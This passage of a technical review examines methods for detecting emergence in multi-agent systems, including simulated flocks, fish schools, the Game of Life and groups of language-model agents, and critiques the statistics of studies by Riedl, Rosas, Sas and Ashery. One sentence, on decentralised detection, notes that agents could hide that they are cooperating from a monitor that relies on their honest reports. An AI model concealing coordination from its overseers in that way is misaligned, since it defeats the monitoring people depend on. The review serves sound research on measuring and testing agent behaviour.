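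To judge whether a pattern is real and how much data is needed, the paper uses the range of singular values that pure noise would produce. With 20 columns of independent noise, each with a standard deviation of 1, this range is about 5.5 to 14.5 after 100 time steps and 95.5 to 104.5 after 10,000. The range narrows relative to the values, so weaker patterns stand out in a longer record.

This method does not compare the group with its parts, so it would find a strong pattern in birds that ignore one another but drift in the same wind. Agents whose bits have a persistent parity would look like noise, because no two of the bits are correlated.

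### Detection by the agents themselves

All of these methods require collecting the agents' records in one place. *Decentralised Detection of Emergence in Complex Adaptive Systems* (O'Toole, Nallur and Clarke, 2017) describes an algorithm called DETect that avoids this by having the agents look for emergence while they run. It relies on feedback from the group to its members. Once a traffic jam has formed, for example, a driver's speed depends much more on the car in front than on an open road.

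The algorithm has four steps:

1. Each agent uses statistical tests to select which of its own properties and which properties of its surroundings to monitor.
2. It tracks the relationship between them over time.
3. If the relationship changes significantly, it consults other agents.
4. If enough of them have noticed a similar change at the same time, they report that emergence has occurred.

*Towards Decentralised Detection of Emergence in Complex Adaptive Systems* (O'Toole, Nallur and Clarke, 2014) found that in five systems, more agents reported new correlations with their surroundings as emergence occurred. Each agent needs only its own observations and some messages, so its work need not grow with the number of joint states.

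The agents detect a change in their circumstances, which may have a cause other than emergence. A sudden rainstorm, for example, would also change how every driver responds to the car in front. A group that has coordinated since it started may show no change. The agents would also miss causal decoupling, in which the macro-level pattern has no effect on any individual. The method also depends on honest reports, so it may be unreliable if the agents have a reason to hide that they are cooperating.

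*A Hierarchical Framework with Spatio-Temporal Consistency Learning for Emergence Detection* (2024) argues that earlier methods based on local observations miss spatial patterns and nonlinear relationships between agents. Its method trains neural networks to represent both the agents and the whole system, and the paper reports more accurate detection on three data sets. However, researchers have to train the networks first, and it may be harder to see what the networks have detected.

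### Running many copies of a large model

Simulating another flock of birds takes little computing, but each turn of a language-model agent requires a call to a large model. Riedl ran 7,150 groups of 3 to 15 agents to compare group sizes and settings, then 600 groups of ten for the main experiment. If every game lasted 15 rounds, the first set would require nearly a million calls and the second 90,000.

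Measuring effective information (EI) directly would take even more computation. For one group of ten two-state agents, setting each joint state 100 times and running one step each time takes 1,024 × 100 × 10 calls, or about a million. For 20 agents, it takes over two billion.

Conversations add to the computing required because agents reread what the others have written. Suppose ten agents each write 200 tokens per round and read the whole previous conversation. After 15 rounds, they have written 30,000 tokens but read 2.1 million. Doubling either the number of agents or the number of rounds roughly quadruples the reading, so the long records that reduce sampling bias take an especially large amount of computing.

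Researchers can pool many short games to get more data, but pooling can create mutual information that is absent within every group. Suppose that in half of the groups, two agents always choose high numbers, and in the other half, they always choose low ones. Neither agent's choice varies within a group, so the mutual information there is zero, but in the pooled record each agent's choice predicts the other's perfectly, and the mutual information is 1 bit. Pooling is safe only if the groups follow the same pattern, or if researchers first remove the differences between groups.

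### Agents with different owners

A researcher who builds all the agents can record everything they do. In a market or on a public platform, the agents may belong to many companies, and each company has only its own agents' logs. The companies may refuse to share these logs because the logs contain trade secrets or customers' private messages.

Calculating Ψ from public messages alone can make one agent's plan look like a property of the group. Suppose two agents each post a bit every round. Agent 2 posts first and chooses at random, while agent 1 has private instructions either to match agent 2's bit every round or to differ from it every round. The public log shows that the bits always match or always differ, but neither agent's posts alone predict which, so Ψ is 1 bit. If the log also includes agent 1's instructions, agent 1's data alone predict the outcome perfectly and Ψ falls to zero.

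Some measures would not require the companies to exchange complete logs. If the macro-level variable is public, such as a price, each company can calculate how well its own agent predicts that variable and report only the result. These results are enough to calculate Ψ, and also Sas and colleagues' corrections if those corrections use minimum mutual information. The companies would have to agree on how to record time and which bins to use. If one company refused to take part, the missing term could make Ψ too high.

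EI and O-information are calculated from the agents' joint states, so separate figures from each company are not enough. A null model for Ψ also requires the companies to cooperate, because the macro-level variable must be recalculated from shifted or recombined records. If the variable is a simple total, each company could shift its own records and report its new contributions. If it is a market price, someone would also need a model of how the agents' actions produce the price.

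## Tests on simulated flocks and other known systems

These measures are worth the effort only if they give the right answers. Researchers can check a thermometer in melting ice, which is at 0°C, but emergence has no agreed reference point. They can instead plant a known pattern in a system, ask people who watch it, or wait to see whether a measure's warnings prove correct.

### Planted patterns

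Researchers who write the agents' rules can check a measure's results against them. Zhang and Liu, for instance, could check that their neural network had recovered the true motion of a weight on a spring. But such a test can easily favour one measure, since researchers tend to build in the kind of pattern their own measure was designed to find.

The table gives three measures for four small systems from earlier sections. For Ψ, the macro-level variable is, in order, the current word, whether the coins differ, the parity, and whether all three agents vote 1. The last column shows the largest increase in effective information (EI) that merging states can produce.

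| System | Do the agents affect one another? | States left by Kubík's subtraction | Ψ (bits) | Gain in EI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents that alternate between aa and bb | Yes | bb | −1 | 0 |
| Two agents that each keep the result of a coin flip | No | None | 1 | 0 |
| Ten agents whose parity tends to persist | Yes | None | 0.53 | 0 |
| Three agents that keep their votes only if all vote 1 | Yes | None | 0.13 | 0.46 |

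The last row assumes that each voter, if alone, could cast either vote.

The three measures do not agree on any of the systems. If they are supposed to detect whether agents affect one another, the subtraction and the gain in EI each miss two of the three interacting groups. Ψ misses one and gives its highest value to the only group whose agents do not interact. However, the researchers behind each measure could reply that they never meant to detect interaction as such, and a planted pattern is a fair test only if people already agree on what the measure should detect.

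Some systems have a right answer that does not depend on any theory of emergence. Luong studied deadlocks, for example, and a program is either deadlocked or not. He compared the grammar method with model checking, an established way to search the states a program can reach. But a measure of emergence adds little where a reliable detector already exists.

A measure can also be tested against later events. Suppose a measure is meant to warn of traffic jams, and 20 of 1,000 simulated mornings end in one. The measure gives a warning before 18 of the jams, and also on 49 (5%) of the other 980 mornings. It therefore catches 90% of the jams, but 73% of its warnings are false. A traffic controller can use these figures to decide whether the measure is worth using, though they don't settle whether a jam is emergent. Studies of simulated flocks have mostly relied on human judgement instead.

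### Asking an observer

Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, propose a test based on an observer's surprise. They took the idea from Alan Turing, who replaced the question of whether a machine is intelligent with the question of whether a person can tell it from a human. Their test has three conditions:

- *Design*: someone builds the system by describing local interactions between its parts.
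- *Observation*: an observer who knows the design describes the behaviour of the whole system in different terms.
- *Surprise*: the link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer.

They tried the test on four cases. A colony of simulated wasps passed. Each wasp places bricks by looking up the arrangement of nearby bricks in a table, and the resulting nests look strikingly like real ones.

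Langton's ant also passed. It walks on a grid of black and white cells. Each time it lands on a cell, it flips the cell's color, then turns left if the cell was black or right if it was white. Eventually, it builds a "highway", a repeating pattern of fixed width that continues indefinitely.

A wall-following robot failed Ronald and colleagues' test for emergence. Its designer, Luc Steels, had given it one behaviour for avoiding obstacles and another for seeking walls. He considered wall-following emergent because neither behaviour uses the robot's distance from the wall. Ronald and colleagues disagreed because anyone who knows the two behaviours can easily work out that the robot will follow walls.

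The last case was the flocking of simulated birds. Ronald and colleagues think it was clearly emergent when it was first reported in 1987, but that it may no longer qualify because animators have used the technique so widely that it surprises nobody.

Denzler left surprise out of his definition for this reason. A flock's Ψ does not fall when animators become familiar with the flock, so surprise is a poor standard for checing such a measure. Surprise can also come from a single agent. If Langton's ant is the only agent, its solo run and the group's run are identical, so Kubík's subtraction leaves nothing. Counting the grid cells as agents too would be a different choice of parts.

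Ronald and colleagues point to a useful safeguard for researchers who think of emergence as a departure from expectations, which is to write those expectations down before watching the system.

### Counting the states of a flock

Craig Reynolds published the simulated birds, which he called "boids", in 1987. Each boid follows three rules:

- *avoidance*: steer away from neighbours that are too close;
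- *alignment*: steer towards the neighbours' average heading;
- *aggregation*: steer towards the neighbours' average position.

With suitable settings, boids form a flock that splits around an obstacle and rejoins on the other side. More researchers have tested their measures on boids than on most other systems, so boids are the best system for comparing results.

Szabo and Teo describe one run of their version with five ducks and five geese on an 8 × 8 grid. The birds kept a fixed formation from step 4, and at step 12 the system returned to its state at step 4, so the run contained 12 different states. The grammar method classed all but the starting state as emergent, and 10 of those 11 states met the researchers' definition of a flock.

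Listing every state after the start would have given equally good agreement. The last eight states also show the same formation in eight different places, so the number of emergent states depends partly on the size of the grid. On a grid 128 cells wide, a formation moving one cell per step would take 128 steps to return to where it started, and the same flock would seem to have many more emergent states.

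The faster version of the method, which scores how far the birds have departed from their solo paths, is no more selective. It classed 4,060 of 4,072 states as emergent in the largest run, with 1,024 birds, and 95 of 133 with four birds on the same grid. One likely reason is that a bird pushed off course once usually stays off course, so birds that met early and then scattered could keep counting as emergent for the rest of the run.

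The result also depends heavily on the threshold. In a run with 64 birds on a 16 × 16 grid, 217 of the 220 states had a degree of interaction of at least 0.2, but only three reached 0.4. Szabo and Teo used 0.1 in their main experiments. They accept this may be too low, but warn that a higher threshold could miss interesting behaviour.

#### Two scores for the same flock

Szabo and colleagues did run two measures on the same simulations. One score rises as the birds get closer to their nearest neighbours. The other counts how many birds are applying a rule that involves their neighbours. Both run from 0 to 1. The table shows how many states fell into each range:

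| Birds | Score | Under 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Distance | 9 | 37 | 91 | 76 | 36 |
| 64 | Counting | 9 | 36 | 78 | 77 | 49 |
| 4,096 | Distance | 147 | 885 | 1,957 | 1,437 | 442 |
| 4,096 | Counting | 1 | 97 | 497 | 1,690 | 2,583 |

The two scores give similar results for 64 birds but not for 4,096. In the larger flock, 9% of the states score at least 0.8 for distance, compared with 53% for counting. The two scores might still rank the states in the same order, but a researcher who chose 0.8 as the threshold would get a very different list of states from each.

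Both scores may be unreliable. In this simulation, the counter goes up when a bird applies the avoidance rule, which drives birds apart. Both scores are also scaled to the highest and lowest values in the same run, so every run contains a state with the top score, even if the birds never form a flock.

Szabo and colleagues also tried a graph comparison, which avoids this problem by using an outside reference. They took the pattern of interactions in a flock of 20 birds and used it to recognise flocking in groups of 16 and of 50 to 100. However, a person first had to decide that the 20 birds were a flock, so the method applies that person's judgement to other groups without testing it.

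### Which flock is the most emergent?

The information-based studies used smaller flocks and varied how strongly the boids avoid one another. Seth tested G-emergence on boids. Rosas and colleagues followed him in studying ten boids and using the flock's centre of mass as the macro-level variable V.

The boids circled a slowly moving centre with no avoidance and scattered when avoidance was strong. In between, small flocks formed and broke up, and the centre of mass traced a smooth path. Ψ was positive only in this intermediate range. Rosas and colleagues report that this agrees with Seth's findings.

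Ψ did not detect emergence at either extreme, but for different reasons. When the boids scattered, the flock's centre of mass was a poor predictor of its own future. When they circled together, it was a very good predictor, but the information each of the ten boids gave separately about that future added up to even more. Rosas and colleagues therefore called the negative result for the tight flock inconclusive.

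The agreement with Seth is weaker evidence than it seems, because both studies used the same kind of flock and the same V, the centre of mass. The aggregation rule in this version also steers each boid towards the centre of the flock, so the centre of mass is already part of the boids' rules. It would not qualify as emergent by Steels's standard, which requires that an emergent behaviour need a new category to describe it.

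Sas and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same settings and random seeds. The boids flew at equal speed on a square 200 units wide, with opposite edges joined, and responded to others within 20 units. The researchers ran each of three avoidance settings 20 times and measured how well each time step predicted the next. The table gives the average results:

| Measure | No avoidance | Avoidance 0.1 | Avoidance 0.2 |
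|---|---|---|---|
| Ψ | −1.39 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Ψ with the first correction | 0.66 | 0.78 | Barely changed |
| Ψ with all corrections | Highest | Middle | Lowest |

Before running the analysis, Sas and colleagues predicted that the intermediate flock would score highest. It did on the original measure and after the first correction. But with the full series of corrections, which should be the most accurate by the theory's standard, the tightly circling flock scored highest.

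This reversal could be a discovery or an error, and the experiment is not enough to tell which. Sas and colleagues suggest that the complete series can also detect emergence driven by redundancy, but want more settings tested before drawing a firm conclusion. A less interesting explanation is that the measure favours tight flocks, whether or not their behaviour is complex. As Sas and colleagues calculate it, the complete series is how well V predicts itself minus how well the best single boid predicts V, and a centre of mass that hardly moves is easy to predict.

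The ranking is also statistically uncertain. After the first correction, the intermediate flock led by 0.12, a little over twice the uncertainty in that difference. The original Ψ for the tight flock averaged −1.39 but varied so much between runs that about four of the 20 values would have been positive if they were normally distributed. Sas and colleagues also report that corrections after the first were negligible, which is hard to reconcile with a change in the ranking.

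The grammar results do not resolve this question, because Szabo and Teo varied the number of birds and the size of the grid but not the strength of avoidance.

#### Boids that ignore one another

The flock with avoidance of 0.2 may be a false positive. Sas and colleagues describe its behaviour as almost random, yet its Ψ was clearly above zero. Ten agents that never interact can also have a positive Ψ, so the flock's positive Ψ might come from the persistence of each boid's own motion.

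An easy check with simulated birds is to switch off all three rules and run the same program. Each boid then flies in a straight line forever. The average velocity never changes within a run, so across many recorded runs its current value predicts its later value as precisely as the recording allows. A single boid's velocity accounts for a tenth of the variation in the average. In each component of velocity, that is about 0.08 bits per boid, or 0.8 bits for all ten, if the velocities are normally distributed. With precise enough recording, Ψ would therefore be higher for these boids than for any of the flocks in the table.

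Sas and colleagues measured how much each boid's distance from the centre of mass changed from one step to the next, rather than using raw velocities. This removes some of the information the boids share by being in the same place, but it creates two other difficulties.

A boid's "own" data now depend on where all the others are. Also, ten changes in distance are not enough to determine where the centre of mass is. The theory requires V to be a function of the agents' recorded states, but if V is the position of the centre, it no longer is. Part of its Ψ could then be spurious, as in the day-of-the-week example.

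### Ten real fish

Sas and colleagues also analysed recordings of ayu, a Japanese fish that swims in schools. Niizato and colleagues had filmed groups of ten from above in a tank 15 cm deep, at 20 frames per second. Sas and colleagues used the first 10,000 frames, or just over eight minutes, from each of six recordings and took the centre of the school as V.

The researchers thought the fish looked like the intermediate boids and expected a similar, positive Ψ. Ψ averaged −0.01 before correction and 0.98 after the first correction. The test for downward causation stayed negative, at −1.28 before correction and −1.10 after it.

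Sas and colleagues treat the original result as a false negative that the correction fixed, which is plausible because the fish were visibly swimming together. However, the first correction adds back shared information, which is never negative, so it can only raise Ψ. It can therefore fix a false negative but not a false positive. This test also could not detect false positives, since a measure that always gave 1 would have passed it.

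A better test would include groups that should fail it, such as artificial schools made by taking one or two fish from each of the six recordings and recalculating the centre. These fish never swam together, so a corrected Ψ near 0.98 would mean that the original value was no evidence of schooling. This check is particularly important at 20 frames per second, because a fish moves so little between frames that its position is easy to predict whatever its neighbours do.

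The study also reports that the information shared by all ten fish was much greater than any additional information shared by smaller groups, a difference that an observer could not see directly. Sas and colleagues interpret this as support for the idea that schooling is egalitarian, with every fish interacting with the others in a similar way.

The result shows at most that the fish were about equally informative, so it does not support such a strong conclusion. Minimum mutual information compares only amounts of information, so the later corrections add nothing if every fish predicts equally well, regardless of which fish is following which.

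### Particles in the Game of Life

Rosas and colleagues tested Ψ on particles in the Game of Life, the term researchers use for gliders and other moving or stable patterns. They placed two particles facing each other on a 15 × 15 grid, varied their types and positions at random, and ran the game for 1,000 steps. V listed which types of particle were present, regardless of where they were.

The types at the start carried 0.99 bits of information about the types at the end. The 225 cells, taken separately, carried a total of 0.41 bits, so Ψ was 0.58. V carried almost no information about any single cell at the end, with a Γ of 0.009. Rosas and colleagues conclude that the particles may be causally decoupled from the cells, although the strict test requires a Γ of exactly zero.

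This agrees with the usual view that particles are a higher level of description. However, the researchers chose V from a catalogue of particles compiled decades earlier, and did not use the measure to find them.

Ψ also depends on how the experimenters set up the collisions. Because they randomized the particles' starting positions, a single living cell was weak evidence about the type of particle it belonged to. If each particle always started in the same place, some cells would be alive for one type and dead for another. Those cells would predict the outcome well on their own, and Ψ would fall even though the Game of Life's rules stayed the same.

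### Brain recordings and gene networks

In the macaque study, V was the wrist position that the regression model calculated from 64 electrode signals. On data that Rosas and colleagues had not used to train the model, Ψ over 8 milliseconds was 1.28 and Γ was 0.05. Ψ stayed positive over intervals of up to about 0.2 seconds.

The researchers had conjectured that information about movement would be emergent, so the sign of the result was not a surprise. The 0.2-second limit was new, but it may reflect how smoothly an arm moves more than how the brain is organised. A wrist barely moves in 8 milliseconds, so any good estimate of its position will closely predict the estimate 8 milliseconds later, while a single noisy electrode will predict it poorly.

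One could check this by calculating Ψ for a random weighted sum of the same 64 signals. If that sum scored as highly, the result would be weak evidence about movement. The electrodes are also a doubtful choice of parts. Rosas and colleagues point out that each electrode in a scalp recording picks up a mixture of sources, and that how this mixing affects the measure is an open question.

Medical diagnoses could provide a test of Ψ. Sas and colleagues cite an unpublished 2021 manuscript by Luppi and colleagues, which reports reduced causal emergence in the brains of chronically unconscious patients. Doctors can establish that a patient is unconscious without calculating Ψ, so this test is more independent than asking whether birds look like a flock. However, damaged brains differ from healthy ones in many ways, and a simpler measure of brain activity might separate the two groups equally well.

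Comparing a system with itself before and after training avoids some of these differences. Pigozzi, Goldstein and Levin (2025) studied models of gene regulatory networks, in which genes switch one another on and off. They report that causal emergence increased after associative conditioning, the kind of training that taught Pavlov's dogs to link a bell with food. Unlike the group behavior of boids or particles, this change can't be seen by watching the system, so it is a better candidate for a new finding. To show that the change reflects learning, one would also need to expose the same networks to the same stimuli in an order that does not condition them.

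## Experiments on groups of language-model agents

Researchers can control groups of language-model agents much more closely than schools of fish. They can give new instructions to randomly chosen groups and repeat the experiment hundreds of times. Riedl did this with a number-guessing game and tested the groups for synergy.

### A game that identical agents cannot win

Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. After each round, every agent is told only whether the total was too high or too low. The agents are not given one another's guesses or the number of players. Goldstone and colleagues, who devised the game, found that groups of people can solve it reliably by taking on specialised roles.

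Suppose the target is 137 and every agent uses binary search, guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The ten guesses add up to 250, then 120, 180, 150, 130 and 140. Each agent has learned that 13 is too low and 14 is too high, so the group is stuck. It would win if three agents guessed 13 and seven guessed 14, but the agents cannot discuss who should guess which number. In Riedl's simulations, agents that rigidly followed binary search won only if the target was divisible by the size of the group.

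Randomness helps break this symmetry. In preliminary games, Riedl varied the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. Raising it from 0 to 1 increased the odds of winning by about 50%, while each extra agent lowered them by about 8%.

For the main experiment, he ran 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts:

- The *plain* prompt explains the game and recommends binary search.
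- The *persona* prompt also gives each agent a character, such as a Serbian engineer who mentors young programmers.
- The *others* prompt gives each agent a character and asks it to consider what roles the other agents might be playing, then adjust its guess to complement theirs.

The "others" prompt instructs agents to produce the behaviour that the study was designed to detect, so it is rather like a planted pattern. If the agents follow the instruction, a good measure of coordination should give groups with this prompt the highest scores.

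### Pairs, triplets and the whole group

Riedl took each agent's guess and subtracted an equal share of the target. With a target of 137, for example, a guess of 15 becomes +1.3. His macro-level variable V is the group's error, which is the sum of these ten numbers. He then calculated:

- the synergy that two agents carry about their joint next state, taking the median over all 45 pairs;
- Ψ, using the group's error as V;
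- the information that three agents together carry about the group's next error, and how much of it goes beyond what the best two of them carry.

He compared the results with those from shuffled records. One shuffle swaps guesses among the agents within each round, to test whether it matters who made which guess. Each round's total stays the same, so V predicts its own future exactly as before, and Ψ can change only through the agents' separate terms. Another shuffle cuts the record into blocks of two rounds and rearranges the blocks, to test whether timing matters.

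The table shows some of the main results. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no effect.

| Test | Plain | Persona | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Ψ higher than in shuffled data | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
| Triplets predict the group's next error | p = 0.97 | p = 0.85 | p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

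Riedl concludes that the groups had a capacity for emergence under all three prompts. The evidence is weakest for the "others" prompt, which had the fewest groups with significant pairwise synergy. After he removed trends over time, the typical pairwise synergy under that prompt was not clearly above that of the shuffled data (p = 0.099).

The case for Ψ depends on pooling the groups. Only about 3.5% of individual groups had a p-value below 0.05, less than the 5% expected by chance. Riedl combined the p-values using Fisher's method, which gives the probability of such low values overall if no group shows the effect. The combined p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶ for each prompt.

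These two results are compatible. If all 600 groups had a p-value of 0.2, none would be significant alone, but the combined p-value would be around 10⁻³⁶. One short game cannot provide strong evidence, though weak evidence from many games adds up. Small, consistent flaws in the shuffled data also add up. Pooling can therefore show that the groups differ from the shuffled data, but not why they differ or which groups are emergent.

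Pairwise synergy has better support, since it was significant in about 32% of individual groups. With a more conservative redundancy formula and a different bias correction, the figure was 20%.

Beating the shuffled data is also easier than meeting the theory's own standard, a Ψ above zero. Riedl reports how far each group's Ψ exceeded the median of its shuffled versions, and the largest excess was 4.9. Ψ cannot be more than 1 bit here, because he sorted V into two bins, so that group's shuffled records must have had a median Ψ of about −3.9 or lower. A group could exceed a median that low and still have a negative Ψ. The comparison is still sensible, because short records push Ψ downwards.

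### Would agents that ignore one another pass?

The group's error is a sum of the agents' numbers, much like the mean of the ten agents that never interact. Shuffling a long record of those ten agents in blocks of two rounds breaks half of the transitions and lowers their Ψ from 0.59 to about 0.02 bits, so their Ψ would exceed that of the shuffled data by 0.57 bits. The median excess in Riedl's games was 0.19, or 0.07 after he removed each agent's straight-line trend.

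This calculation uses the shuffle described in the study's appendix, which moves all the agents' rounds together. The main text instead describes a shuffle that preserves each agent's dynamics but breaks the alignment between agents. Under that shuffle, agents that never interact would have almost no excess, so it matters a lot which one Riedl used.

He also used the simulated binary searchers as a baseline, subtracting their behaviour from that of the real agents and repeating the tests on what was left. The median excess in Ψ was still clearly above zero, at 0.11.

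This baseline addresses the possibility that the agents only seem coordinated because they all react to the same feedback, but it does not address the problem of sums. The simulated agents are identical and have no randomness, whereas a GPT-4.1 agent may have habits of its own, such as staying close to its last guess whatever the others do. Subtracting the same simulated path from every agent leaves these habits in the data, so the sum's past values can still predict its later ones.

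The results also depend on how the data are prepared. When Riedl sorted guesses into three bins instead of two, removing straight-line trends left clear pairwise synergy with the plain and persona prompts but none with the "others" prompt (p = 0.99). Subtracting the binary searchers left significant pairwise synergy only with the "others" prompt (p = 0.025).

Riedl considers the binary-search baseline the stricter test and takes the result as evidence that only the others prompt produced coordination beyond shared feedback. That may be right, but a p-value of 0.025 is weak evidence when the study includes dozens of tests and a reasonable alternative gives the opposite result.

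A closer control would be to give ten new agents a recorded sequence of "too high" and "too low" feedback. The agents would still have personas, randomness and common feedback, but their guesses would no longer affect the feedback. If their Ψ was as high as in a real game, a Ψ that high would not be evidence of interaction.

### What the others prompt changed

The others prompt had its clearest effect on triplets. In groups given this prompt, three agents together predicted the group's next error, but not in groups given either of the other prompts. This could reflect teamwork, but it could also occur if all three agents' outputs rose and fell with the group's error, in which case any one of them would predict it just as well.

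To check for this, Riedl compared each triplet with its best pair. The third agent added almost nothing under the persona prompt or the others prompt. It added a little under the plain prompt, and he attributes this to passing coincidences. He concludes that the agents given the others prompt had aligned themselves with the group's total, which made the group's behaviour "robust but informationally redundant". The others prompt therefore made groups more predictable, but there is little sign that it made them more synergistic. This fits poorly with the study's broader claim that prompts can turn "mere aggregates" into "higher-order collectives".

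Riedl also tested whether some agents consistently guessed higher than others, or changed their guesses faster. These differences were least common with the plain prompt, more common with the persona prompt, and most common with the others prompt. The choice of personas from the 20 available made no detectable difference. These results suggest that personas give agents stable habits, but an agent can have such habits without responding to the group.

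The agents' written reasoning mentions other players. One agent given the others prompt chose the midpoint of its range because it expected clever companions to guess 8 and 10, so that their guesses would bracket the number. But that strategy only makes sense if each agent is trying to hit the number alone. In this game the guesses are added together, so a high guess and a low guess cancel out.

The prompts did not significantly change how often GPT-4.1 groups won. Groups that fail keep playing and have more time to develop patterns, which makes it hard to tell whether synergy helps. Riedl therefore measured synergy and redundancy over only the first ten rounds, and reweighted the data to account for the 23% of groups that finished sooner. Neither quantity predicted success alone, but each was more strongly associated with winning when the other was high (p = 0.014).

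In his interpretation, redundancy keeps the agents on a shared goal while synergy lets them contribute different things. This is plausible and matches research on human teams. However, he randomised the prompts, not the synergy, so some other feature of a group could have affected both its synergy and its chance of winning. He also estimated that the others prompt raised success indirectly, by raising synergy (p = 0.053). The prompt did not significantly raise success overall, so any such benefit was either too small to detect or offset by some harm.

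#### Other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, running 100 groups with each prompt. The last column pools all three prompts:

| Model | Wins, plain | Wins, persona | Wins, others | Ψ by Fisher's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | p = 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | p = 0.015 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | p = 0.66 |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% | p = 0.0002 |

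Personas seem to have helped Gemini and Qwen3, but asking agents to think about others brought no clear further gain for any model. Gemini won most often, yet Fisher's method gave no evidence that its Ψ was raised. A separate test of the median excess, on data without trends, gave strong evidence for Gemini with the persona and others prompts. The same test was positive for the smallest model, Llama 8B, with the plain prompt (p = 0.011), although those groups lost 89% of their games. Ψ is therefore not closely tied to success here.

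Differences between agents are not enough for success either. In 86% of the Llama 8B groups with the plain prompt, the agents had significantly different habits, but they mostly alternated between guessing too high and too low.

Qwen3 agents often got stuck reasoning in circles, a failure that none of the measures was designed to detect. An agent would note that 8 was too low and 9 too high, see that no whole number lies between them, and reread the instructions, without concluding that the others had changed their guesses. Some agents considered this but could not decide what to do. Riedl found the problem by reading the agents' reasoning and reduced it by telling them to repeat their last guess if they caught themselves reconsidering more than once.

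### Biases that appear in a population

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, compared groups with their members without an information measure. In their experiment, two agents from a population of 24 meet at random, and each picks a letter from a list of ten. If the letters match, both gain points, and otherwise both lose points. Each agent remembers its last five meetings, but its prompt does not mention that it belongs to a population.

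With three of the four models, the whole population was using the same letter by round 15, while Llama 2 took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also agreed on a letter. Any letter would have worked equally well, but populations settled on some far more often than others, and the most common choices differed between models.

Ashery and colleagues tested whether populations settled on those letters because each agent already preferred them. They looked at agents' first choices, when the agents had no memories. Llama 3 and 3.1 agents favoured some of the ten letters, but Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents had no significant preference. With only two letters to choose from, no model had a significant preference at first, yet the populations still settled on one letter more often than the other.

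The researchers traced how the bias develops in a game with the letters M and Q. After a successful first meeting, agents repeated their letter 99.4% of the time, and after a failed one, they switched 97.3% of the time. Their choices were still balanced at the second meeting but not by the third. After one history of two failed meetings, an agent chose M 84.8% of the time, but after the same history with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. An unbiased agent would choose M in the first case as often as Q in the second.

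This last result shows that a researcher can detect the bias in a single agent by writing an invented history into its prompt and seeing how it responds. The agents seemed unbiased when tested alone because the test gave them empty memories. As with Kubík's subtraction, the conclusion depends on what counts as running an agent "alone".

The finding still matters for safety testing because few people would think to test a model with thousands of invented histories. The population produces those histories itself and amplifies the small biases they reveal. It may also amplify biases present from the start but too small to detect. Ashery and colleagues' mathematical model shows that if each agent slightly prefers one of two names, the population quickly converges on that name. A researcher would need about 20,000 first choices to have a good chance of detecting a 51% to 49% preference.

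The collective bias also affects how easily a population switches letters. The researchers added agents that always used the losing letter, and once there were enough of them, all the other agents switched to it. It took a larger minority to make a population abandon the letter that populations favoured than to make it abandon the other one.

Ψ would have limited use in this experiment. Once the agents have all settled on a letter, nothing in the record varies, so every mutual information is zero. The interesting variation is between populations, so a researcher would have to compare many runs to see it.

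#### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the results would look the same if the models had learned about such games in training. Researchers have studied this "naming game" for years, and all players usually converge on one name. A model that recognised the game could be reproducing that known result.

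*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that such a model would ignore what happened in the game and immediately choose a predetermined letter. It also points out that the strength and direction of the collective bias vary between models, and that recognising a game does not stop a model from taking its prompt literally.

The variation between models is weak evidence, because models have different training data and could have absorbed different things. The mirrored histories are better evidence, because knowing the naming game might teach an agent that players converge, but would not explain why it treats M and Q differently after equivalent experiences. The dispute matters more for the claim that the agents invented a convention spontaneously than for comparing the group with its parts. Agents follow some rule in either case, and one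 can still test whether that rule accounts for the population's behavior.

### The case for information decomposition

Riedl and Rosas think disputes like these are hard to settle because AI researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" to mean different things. Some mean that a team outperforms its members, others that components inside a model interact, and others that a person works better with an AI. Under the common criterion Riedl and Rosas propose, a system's behaviour is emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about an outcome relevant to the task. This would make claims of emergence testable, since a researcher could find that the synergy was zero.

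They regard existing tests, such as the gain from combining several models, as partial measures of the same underlying quantities. They want researchers to say which of those quantities a test measures, but do not insist that everyone calculate a full decomposition.

They also arrange the evidence in five steps, from detecting synergy to predicting something new. The table applies these steps to Riedl's game and to a study by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues of attention heads, which are components of a language model that determine which earlier parts of a text the model uses.

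| Step | Attention heads | Guessing game |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Synergy between pairs of heads | Pairwise synergy and Ψ |
| Localise | Middle layers of the model | Pairs of agents, not triplets; stable roles |
| Identify causes | Disable selected heads | Assign prompts at random |
| Control | Retrain the synergistic regions | Ask agents to think about others |
| Predict | Untested conjectures | An untested conjecture |

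The evidence from attention heads is stronger at the third step because disabling heads directly tests whether they matter. Disabling the most synergistic heads damaged performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones. Networks with random weights did not have the same concentration of synergy in the middle layers, so training must have produced it.

Random assignment of prompts in the guessing game shows that a prompt can change the measures, but it doesn't show that synergy changes the group's performance. The claim of control is also doubtful. Riedl and Rosas write that the others prompt "shifts coordination toward synergy dominance", but in Riedl's results, fewer groups had significant pairwise synergy with that prompt, and he describes their behaviour as redundant. Riedl and Rosas predict that text requiring a model to reason about other people's beliefs will activate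 its synergistic heads more strongly. Testing this would provide evidence about single models, and only indirectly about groups.

#### Would simpler measures do?

Riedl and Rosas argue that ordinary mutual information and O-information are useful but can fail to distinguish different situations, though they expect some critics to say these measures would work just as well. For example, a researcher who learns only that three agents predict the group's next error cannot tell whether the agents complement or copy one another.

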